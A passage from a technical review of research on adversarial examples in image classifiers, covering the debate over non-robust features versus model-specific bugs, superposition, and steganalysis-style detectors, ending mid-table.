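Inferring from these accuracies that perturbations contain useful features requires several premises. One is that the perturbations gave the new classifier only non-robust features to learn from. Goh challenged this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling makes it uncorrelated with the assigned label. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can't reverse the feature, but it can shift it by 0.1 towards the target, which makes it slightly correlated with the assigned label. A classifier could learn from this slight correlation even though the feature is robust. Nakkiran gives a similar example. An attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may just make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky.

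To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, using the randomly relabelled images. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh describes this as 23.5% out of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so robust features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance. The true share could be larger, because a deep network can extract more than a linear classifier. Mouton and colleagues also chose their targets at random, so robust features may explain some of the accuracy they report.

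The leak doesn't affect the fixed version, because its robust features still indicate the original class and a small perturbation can't change that. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% on it, below chance. He found no evidence of leakage and called the fixed version's result plausible support for the original thesis. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed version partly to rule out this leak. The case for features should therefore rest on the fixed version's 43.7%, since the more often quoted 63.3% is weaker evidence.

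Another premise is that the new classifier's accuracy came from the perturbations. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and used it to label the training set. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the 18,768 mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the mislabelled clothing correctly classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits.

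Wallace explains the result as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how that network classifies images. On this account, the relabelling experiment is another case of learning from a network's errors, which can happen without perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this but dispute the conclusion. If a network labels a horse on grass a "frog", it has probably associated green backgrounds with frogs. That association is wrong for this picture but helps on average, and a second network can learn it from the mistake. The second network is therefore learning a feature. If the association were only an accident of the first network, the second would learn something useless and do badly on the test set. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that their experiment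 works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot simply be recovering the first's weights.

This answers most of the objection, but enough labelled points of any kind, even points that exploit accidents, might still reveal a network's entire behaviour, including its use of good features. Wallace's clothing experiment suggests that this can happen with easy tasks. The best evidence against it for CIFAR-10 comes from Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that fooled the original network just as reliably, but a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images.

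Theory gives some support to both sides. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to each other. They showed that an attack towards the label $t$ produces the perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, t\; \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k}{\big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k \big\rVert},$$

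where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the training images and their labels, and the $\lambda_k$ are positive weights. The perturbation looks like static but is a sum of training images, with the two classes entering with opposite signs. They also considered perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. This removes accidental help from the pictures, such as a horse in the background of a frog image labelled "horse". Classifiers trained on the perturbed noise still gave accurate predictions on natural data.

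Applying the formula to the toy model with its extra noise coordinates, and weighting every training image equally, gives a rough illustration. In a weak coordinate, the average of $y_k x_k$ is around 0.1. In a pure noise coordinate it should be zero, but with $N$ training images it is typically off by $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000. The accidental part of the perturbation is therefore as large as the informative part when there is little data, but the informative part dominates as the data grows.

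In their later paper, Kumano and colleagues extended the result to wide two-layer networks and to any distribution of data. They proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier trained on the mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as the original one. This holds even for data whose labels are meaningless. The theorem explains how perturbations transmit what a classifier has learned, which is close to Wallace's account. It doesn't explain why what the classifier learned also holds for new images. The evidence that it does is the accuracy on the test set.

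The last premise is that the patterns the new classifier learned are also what fooled the original one. The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations from standard attacks contain useful features, but they could contain accidents too. The new classifier's accuracy would then still come from the features alone, so the experiment can't determine how much of an attack's effect each part causes.

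### Is the definition too loose?

Some critics accept the experiments but object to the definitions. Goh pointed out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as a useful, non-robust feature. An example in the extended toy model is the sum of the 1,000 noise coordinates, scaled to a variance of 1, plus the strong coordinate, with the total then rescaled. Its usefulness is 0.64 on natural images and about −4 under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.2, so it meets the definition. But all of its usefulness comes from the strong coordinate, and nearly all of its fragility comes from the noise.

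Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition "vacuous". He argues first that every data distribution has non-robust features under this definition, so their presence reveals nothing about the data. He argues second that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all natural data. In the toy model, for example, the strong coordinate is always exactly +1 or −1 in natural images. We can define a new feature that equals the strong coordinate at those two values and has the opposite sign everywhere else. The two features agree on every natural image, but even the slightest change to the coordinate reverses the sign of the new one. Whether a classifier is fragile then depends on which of the two features it learned, which is a fact about the classifier.

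Engstrom and colleagues concede to Goh that their framework allows such mixtures, and that finding a more precise definition is important future work. But they argue that their experiments are stricter than the definition. If the original classifier had relied on Goh's mixture, the attack in the fixed version would have reversed only the useless part. The useful part would still have indicated the original class, so the new classifier would have learned to associate it with the wrong label and failed the test. The same reasoning applies to Nakkiran's twin. An attack could reverse it only by moving the strong coordinate off its natural values, and a classifier trained on the result would learn little that helps with natural images.

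Nakkiran is right that the formal definition of a feature doesn't identify a property of the data alone. But the experimental result doesn't depend on that definition, because it can be stated without the word "feature": small perturbations made by attacking one classifier are enough to teach another to classify ordinary images.

### Useful for which kind of training?

Li and colleagues question whether these features are truly useful. They argue that a useful feature should help under several kinds of training, as the features people rely on do. Ordinary training is supervised, meaning that the network learns from labels. Li and colleagues used three self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches up altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. After each kind of training,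 they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieves on ordinary images.

Li and colleagues used "non-robust" training images from the matching procedure that produced the robustified set, with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They did not use the relabelled images. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four kinds of training was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. The 2019 replies were written too early to address this.

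At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Each non-robust image looks like one photograph but has the label of another, and only a faint pattern connects it to that label. Learning this pattern does little to help a network trained without labels, because the visible picture is much more useful for filling in patches or removing noise. The network may therefore not learn the pattern even if the pattern predicts the label well. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, so a low score under self-supervised training doesn't show that the pattern is useless in their sense.

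When Li and colleagues made non-robust images from a contrastive network, contrastive learning on those images reached 60.02%, while supervised learning reached only 18.71%. Different kinds of training thus seem to pick out different fragile patterns, even from the same photographs.

A feature's usefulness also depends on the images the classifier is given. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. The ordinary network scored higher on clean tissue slides (88.55% against 76.08%), but the adversarially trained network scored higher on slides that had been blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded (45.78% against 24.89%).

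Even on clean images, a feature that helps on average can mislead in individual cases. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of ordinary and robust networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In each pair, the ordinary network alone was right on 8% to 12% of the photographs, and the robust network alone on 4% to 5%, so non-robust features helped more often than they hurt. Removing high frequencies let one ordinary network correctly label 31.8% of the photographs that only its robust counterpart had got right. That figure probably overstates the harm done by non-robust features, because the network had got all of those photographs wrong, so any change could only raise its score.

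Engstrom and colleagues explicitly reject the stronger reading of their title, that adversarial examples are never bugs. Nakkiran's adversarial examples without useful features show that some are bugs, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate type that the features theory doesn't cover. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

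## Which adversarial examples use features and which do not

Some adversarial examples add or remove patterns that predict the label in natural images, and the features view describes these well. Others, usually called bugs, exploit a quirk of one trained network and fail on other networks. The noise view describes these model-specific examples well. The attack method and its perturbation budget largely determine which kind an attacker gets.

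### Fooling one network but not its siblings

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different parameters if their training starts from different random values. Such siblings should learn many of the same useful patterns, because the patterns are in the data, but their accidents should differ. Nakkiran used this to make model-specific examples on purpose. He trained a target network $f$ on CIFAR-10 along with ten siblings $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, then searched for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimised

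$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $t$ is the wrong class, $y$ is the true class and $L$ is a network's error measured against the given label. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class, and ordinary PGD uses only this term. The second keeps the siblings on the true class.

The toy model shows why this should avoid features. Suppose the target is the overfitted classifier with 1,000 extra coordinates of pure noise, and it has ten siblings with the same weights on the real coordinates but random signs on the noise ones. The attacker adds the target's margin for the wrong label to the siblings' average margin for the right one, and shifts each coordinate in whichever direction raises the total. On a real coordinate, the two terms cancel because the weights are the same. On a noise coordinate, the siblings' weights mostly cancel one another,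 so the target's own weight decides the direction. The attacker therefore shifts only the noise coordinates, which fools the target but hardly affects a new sibling.

Nakkiran tested his examples on a newly trained sibling that had played no part in the attack, and counted a success only if it gave the same wrong class. He also repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with them:

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new sibling | New classifier gives the true label | New classifier gives the shifted label |
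|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The 2.5% accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give. This is the expected result if the perturbations contain nothing useful about the true classes and the new classifier can learn only the visible content.

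Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that adversarial examples that are just bugs are also abundant. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their reply, but also saw some support for their own theory in the result. They had already found that networks that learn more from the relabelled images are also easier to fool with transferred attacks. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend because they don't transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

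Model-specific examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran built a data set of all-black and all-white images, with a little random variation in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. But when he trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. The old explanation, overfitting, is correct in this case, because the network became fragile only as it fitted the wrong labels, which forced its output to change abruptly between nearly identical images.

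### How often PGD finds each kind

An ordinary attacker has no reason to spare the siblings. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often PGD produces model-specific examples anyway. For each attacked network they trained four siblings and averaged the siblings' outputs into a single set of probabilities, $\tilde f$. They then scored each successful attack by how far it moved that average:

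$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the attacked one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the siblings' outputs for a clean image of the true class and a clean image of the target class. Suppose $\rho_{y,t}$ is 0.8 for cats and dogs, and an attack that makes the target network classify a cat as a dog moves the siblings' average output by 0.04. The score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so the example is almost entirely model-specific. A score of 1 would mean that the perturbation changed the siblings' outputs as much as replacing the cat with a real dog typically does.

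The measure assumes that siblings learn nearly the same decision boundaries, and therefore that anything that moves their average must have changed patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues note that this assumption will fail for some data sets and designs, particularly where results vary a lot between training runs.

They attacked a standard network on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and got these results:

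| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most of the successful attacks barely affect the siblings. At 8/255, a common budget in CIFAR-10 research, almost none are model-specific by this measure. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the share below 0.10 fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

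These percentages are shares of successful attacks, and the number of successful attacks changes with the budget. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 94.1% of clean images correctly, so the attack flipped roughly 28% of all test images at 1/255 and 90% at 3/255. Low-scoring examples came from about 18% of test images at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255, so their number doubled even though their share of successful attacks fell. Their number dropped only at higher budgets, to about 14% of test images at 5/255 and almost none at 8/255. Many images that gave a model-specific example at 3/255 must have given a feature-using one at 8/255, so whether an example uses features depends on the attack's budget as well as on the image.

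Crawford and colleagues explain that exploiting a quirk often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a feature. Once the perturbation budget is large enough for both, PGD tends to change features, because predictive patterns shaped the network throughout training and so strongly influence its gradient.

The 64.3% probably overstates how many small attacks avoid features altogether. In the toy model, suppose the real coordinates of an image give a margin of 12 for the right label, but one overfitted classifier's accidental weights subtract 10, leaving 2. Shifting every weak coordinate by 0.015 against the label lowers the margin by 3, which flips this classifier's prediction. Sibling classifiers whose accidental weights have little effect on this image go from a margin of 12 to 9 and stay more than 99.9% confident in the right label. The score would be close to zero, although the perturbation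 changed only useful features. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect the two kinds of adversarial example to lie on a continuum.

Two other tests show that the examples at the ends of that continuum differ in more than how well they transfer. Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's learning test and got similar results. With fixed relabelling, a new classifier scored 33.4% on true labels after learning from ordinary PGD examples and 7.8% after learning from model-specific ones. With random relabelling, the scores were 62.0% and 11.3%.

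The second test used augmentations, which are random changes made to training images so that a network learns patterns that survive them. Crawford and colleagues had trained their network with flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, and they applied the same changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples still had the wrong label. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the true label. This difference matters for detectors that classify an image before and after changing it. The test compared ordinary PGD examples with deliberately model-specific ones at a large budget, so it doesn't show that the low-scoring examples at 1/255 are equally unstable.

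### Two weaknesses, two repairs

If model-specific and feature-using examples exploit different weaknesses, it should be possible to repair one without the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its error low under the worst small change to its parameters, comes close to doing this. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

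SAM didn't make the features any harder to attack. Crawford and colleagues measured this by following the siblings' gradient instead of the target's and recording the smallest perturbation that fooled the target. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size of this perturbation was 0.38 for both the ordinary network and the SAM network, but 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. SAM mostly removes quirks, whereas adversarial training also makes a network rely on patterns that take about four times as large a perturbation to change.

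Adversarial training protects against model-specific examples at small budgets, even though they make up a larger share of the attacks that succeed. At 5/255, 42.8% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10, compared with 14.5% for the ordinary network. But the attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.8% to 78.8%, so low-scoring examples came from about 4% of all test images, compared with about 14% for the ordinary network.

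The same measure helps explain why ordinary training on the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues gives so much less protection than adversarial training. At 8/255, the network trained on robustified images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images scored below 0.10, so most of them used features. This counts against one possible explanation, that robust features leave a network open to model-specific attacks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had found fragile patterns in images that were supposed to lack them. The choice of data set therefore can't determine which patterns a network uses to recognise its classes.

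### In the perturbation or in the sum?

A new classifier learns from the whole perturbed image, and the sibling models also respond to the whole image, so neither test shows whether the perturbation is evidence for the wrong class by itself or only when added to a particular photograph.

The toy model's classifier is a weighted sum, so the margin of the attacked image is the margin of the original plus the margin of the perturbation. Given only the perturbation, with 0.2 in every weak coordinate, the classifier would choose the target label with a margin of 40. This may not hold for neural networks, which are not weighted sums and whose response to a pattern can depend on what surrounds it.

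Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave a network the image, the perturbation and their sum separately. They compared the logits for all 1,000 ImageNet classes using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If the sum's logits closely follow those of one part, that part dominates the result.

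The method gives sensible results on simpler mixtures. For one pair of photographs added together, the sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with one photograph's logits and 0.19 with the other's, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, 445 sums got the same label as one of their photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's logits had the higher correlation with the sum's. The logits of a photograph with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) still had a correlation of 0.91 with the original photograph's logits.

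Zhang and colleagues then tested a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images. Theirs was designed to make the network classify images as "sea lion". The logits for the attacked photograph correlated closely with those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the original photograph. They argue that in this case the perturbation is the feature and the image is the noise.

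If so, an attacker should be able to build a universal perturbation on almost any background. Zhang and colleagues built universal perturbations using photographs from unrelated collections instead of ImageNet, and these worked nearly as well. But white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds, so a photograph is not quite interchangeable with noise.

Perturbations made for a single image gave the opposite result. The attacked image's logits still mostly followed those of the original, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, yet the predicted label changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms a feature only in combination with its image. This is plausible because PGD calculates its gradient at that image and can build on what the image already contains.

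But a perturbation that looks like noise could still contain a feature that other content hides. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to uncover such features by averaging perturbations across networks. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies on each of 270 networks and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. The attacks were untargeted, so the perturbations mainly had to weaken the evidence for the true class. Averaging should keep what the networks have in common and cancel what is particular to each one. In the toy model, averaging over 270 overfitted classifiers would leave the shift of 0.2 in each weak coordinate unchanged but reduce the shift in a typical noise coordinate to about 0.012.

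The averaged perturbations often showed a faint negative of the original object, such as the outline of a shark. Menn and colleagues then tested whether a network that had not contributed to the average could identify the original object from the perturbation alone, choosing among 20 classes. Its accuracy was about 5% with perturbations from a single network, the same as guessing. Its accuracy with averaged perturbations was 56% for an attack closely related to PGD and 38% for two others. People who saw the averaged perturbations from the first attack were right 80.7% of the time.

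The part of the perturbations that networks share also causes much of the drop in accuracy. Menn and colleagues scaled all the perturbations to the same size and tested them on four networks, whose accuracy on clean images averaged 81.8%. Perturbations from one network lowered this to 63.3%, and perturbations averaged across networks lowered it to 13.2%. Keeping only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while keeping only the part outside lowered it to between 61% and 69%. A single network's perturbation can therefore contain real features even when neither a person nor another network can detect them.

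How recognisable a perturbation looks is also a poor guide to how useful its features are. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021), universal perturbations contained visible hints of birds, dog heads and cars, and the most recognisable patches were also the best at fooling the network. But in the paper's random relabelling experiment on ten broad ImageNet classes, training on universal perturbations gave only 23.2% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for perturbations that each had to work on 16 images and 74.5% for perturbations made for single images. Some of the gap may arise because reusing a perturbation gives the new classifier fewer distinct patterns to learn from.

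Universal perturbations also transferred less well between networks. Zhang and colleagues made one on ResNet152 that caused that network to classify 70.2% of images as "sea lion", but it did so for at most 1.6% of images on any of the four other networks they tried. Zhang and colleagues use "feature" to mean a pattern that dominates one network's output, while Ilyas and colleagues mean a pattern that predicts the label in natural data. A universal perturbation can easily dominate a network's output while predicting the label in natural data only weakly.

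Park and colleagues also tested how much a perturbation's position matters by moving perturbations sideways or up and down while keeping the photographs still. Universal perturbations often still worked, but perturbations made for one image did no better than chance once they had moved more than eight pixels. This is compatible with 95.1% of PGD examples surviving random crops and rotations, because those changes move the image and the perturbation together. An ordinary PGD perturbation can form a stable feature with its photograph but lose its effect when the two no longer line up.

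### Superposition

The superposition account starts from how networks store features. Each feature has a direction in a layer's activations, and when there are more features than units, the directions overlap and the features interfere with one another. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$ with length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

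The sum is interference from the other features, and it usually stays small because most features are absent from any one image. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05. If a natural image contains five of them at full strength, they add 0.25 to the reading of feature $j$. An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.1 adds 2. As in the earlier toy model, many small changes in the right direction have a large combined effect.

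*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions, using small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. But vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition.

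The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that fewer features overlapped. In the last stage of an ordinary network, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while images attacked with FGSM activated hardly any more.

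If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should generally reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often doesn't. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses per unit. In small networks that had to separate ten classes, adversarial training cut the number of features by up to 60%. With two classes, it increased the number, at most doubling it. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. They suggest that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while networks without it have to drop some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But their results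 rule out the claim that robustness always requires less superposition.

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They designed an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. Their network compressed the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then read off each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. The most efficient perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

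$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

If the class vectors overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes other than $j$ and $k$. PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction as the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the margin in a linear network and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree with or without superposition.

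In a control experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned class vectors that didn't overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Changing the input changed the network's answer only when it also changed the correct answer.

They also varied how the inputs were correlated, which determines how freely a network can arrange its features. With independent inputs, different networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between them, but 98% transferred when strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

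Results on photographs are mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether the overlap between class vectors predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one attack that turned a truck into a "car", the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. But widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under an attack with a budget of 2/255 only from 11.5% to 13.8%, even though the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Most of the vulnerability must therefore have another source, possibly interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient,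 but not necessary, to cause adversarial examples.

Superposition describes how a network stores features, whereas the two views differ on what a perturbation contains, so superposition doesn't fit fully into either one. In the truck example, the perturbation adds evidence for a ship, which is a real feature of natural images and so isn't noise. But this evidence doesn't indicate a car, and it helps the attack only because this network stores ship and car in overlapping directions.

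The relabelling experiment is also hard to explain by interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest, without testing it, that a new classifier can learn from attacked images because the images contain combinations of useful patterns. But a classifier trained on images with extra evidence for ships and the label "car" would learn to confuse ships with cars. To do well on ordinary photographs, it would also need some evidence for cars in its training images. The formula of Stevinson and colleagues allows for this, because the perturbation raises the evidence for both the target class and the classes that overlap with it.

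Superposition can produce both kinds of adversarial example. If chance determines how a network arranges its features, attacks that exploit the overlaps between features will be model-specific. If the data lead every network to the same arrangement, the attacks will transfer, even when part of the perturbation is evidence for an unrelated class. The siblings used by Crawford and colleagues would then be vulnerable to the same attack, and it would score high. A high score is therefore good evidence that networks trained on the same data are vulnerable to the same perturbation, but weaker evidence that the perturbation contains features of the target class.

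## Detectors that see only the image

An image-only detector can look for traces of tampering if perturbations are noise, because altered pixels won't quite fit the pixels around them. But if perturbations add features of another class, every pattern in the altered image may also occur in natural images, so tampering may leave no such trace. Most published designs are based on the assumption that perturbations are noise.

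### Methods from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, and steganalysis detects such messages. Goodfellow and his co-authors, who made the panda example, called adversarial examples "a sort of accidental steganography". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) followed up this comparison in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* by applying two standard steganalysis methods to attacked photographs.

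Both methods start by removing most of the picture. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a filter can predict each pixel from its neighbours and subtract the prediction. The remainder is called the residual. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used a simple filter that adds up half of each of the four pixels above, below, left and right, then subtracts a quarter of each of the four corner pixels. Take this patch of brightness values, on a scale of 0 to 255:

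$$\begin{pmatrix}100&102&104\\101&103&105\\102&104&106\end{pmatrix}$$

The four side pixels add up to 412, and so do the four corners. The prediction for the centre is therefore 206 − 103 = 103, which matches its actual value, so the residual is 0. If an attacker adds 2 to the centre pixel, the residual becomes 2, the full size of the change. If the attacker adds 2 to all nine pixels, the residual stays at 0. The filter keeps irregularities between neighbouring pixels and removes smooth content, including smooth perturbations.

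Removing the image content helps because the content is much larger than the hidden signal. *Yedrouj-Net* (2018), a steganalysis network, applies 30 of these filters before any learning, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, adds that fixed filters speed up training and are probably necessary when there are only a few thousand training images. With more data, a network can learn its own filters.

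Liu and colleagues tested two methods. The smaller one, SPAM, subtracts each pixel from its neighbour and estimates how likely each difference is, given the two differences before it. It considers only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. SPAM estimates these probabilities once for horizontal and vertical neighbours and once for diagonal ones, giving 686 numbers per image. The larger method, the spatial rich model (SRM), predicts each pixel in 45 ways and counts combinations of four neighbouring prediction errors, giving 34,671 numbers. A group of simple linear classifiers then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones.

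Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and attacks on VGG-16, a widely used network. They trained a separate detector for each attack. Averaged over clean and attacked images, the accuracies were:

| Attack | SPAM | SRM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ budget 2/255 | 94.6% | 97.7% |
| FGSM in many small steps, L∞ budget 2/255 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| DeepFool (minimum-norm) | 85.2% | 94.7% |
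| C&W (minimum-norm, κ = 0) | 68.7% | 89.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The methods do well against fixed-budget attacks, even when no colour value changes by more than two steps, but less well against minimum-norm attacks. The SRM detector for C&W also flagged 12% of clean images. DDN, the attack used on the retriever, makes still fainter perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an SRM accuracy of 65.6% against DDN, compared with 99.7% against PGD.

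Liu and colleagues also say that their method does poorly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. The overfitted classifier in the toy model helps explain why size matters. Its attacker shifts each of the 1,000 extra noise coordinates up or down by 0.2, which raises their average square from 1 to 1.04, whatever the classifier's weights are. Across clean images, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a detector that scores images by it has an AUROC of only about 0.73. With 150,000 noise coordinates, about as many numbers as in a 224 by 224 colour image, the standard deviation falls below 0.004, and the same attack would raise the average by 11 standard deviations. Detection is harder in real photographs because they differ widely in how much fine texture they contain.

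### Why steganalysis networks avoid early pooling

Networks that recognise objects usually contain pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with its average or maximum. Pooling makes it easier to recognise an object wherever it appears, but it also removes the small irregularities that a steganalysis network needs. If a perturbation adds 2 to two pixels in a block of four and subtracts 2 from the other two, the block's average doesn't change.

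Chaumont compares pooling to denoising and advises against shrinking the image in a network's first blocks. In *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (2015), removing pooling improved classification results by more than 8%, though the task was unusually easy because the sender used the same secret key for every image. The network in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019) has an enlarged front part without pooling, to avoid suppressing the hidden signal. Later layers can still pool, and most steganalysis networks use average pooling there instead of max pooling.

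### Noise maps and the image together

*Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explicitly treats perturbations as a kind of noise. It starts from total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ across the whole image. On ImageNet, total variation averaged 13,390 for clean images and 15,394 after a PGD attack, an increase of 15%.

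Their detector has two branches. One receives the colour image, and the other receives three noise maps made with SRM filters. The detector multiplies the outputs of the two branches position by position, which lets it respond to combinations, such as strong residuals in an area that should be smooth, like a clear sky. A small network then classifies the image as adversarial or not.

Gao and colleagues trained the detector on PGD images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, using ten ImageNet classes, then tested it with other budgets. They also tested each branch alone. Against PGD, the AUROCs were:

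| L∞ budget | Colour image alone | Noise maps alone | Both |
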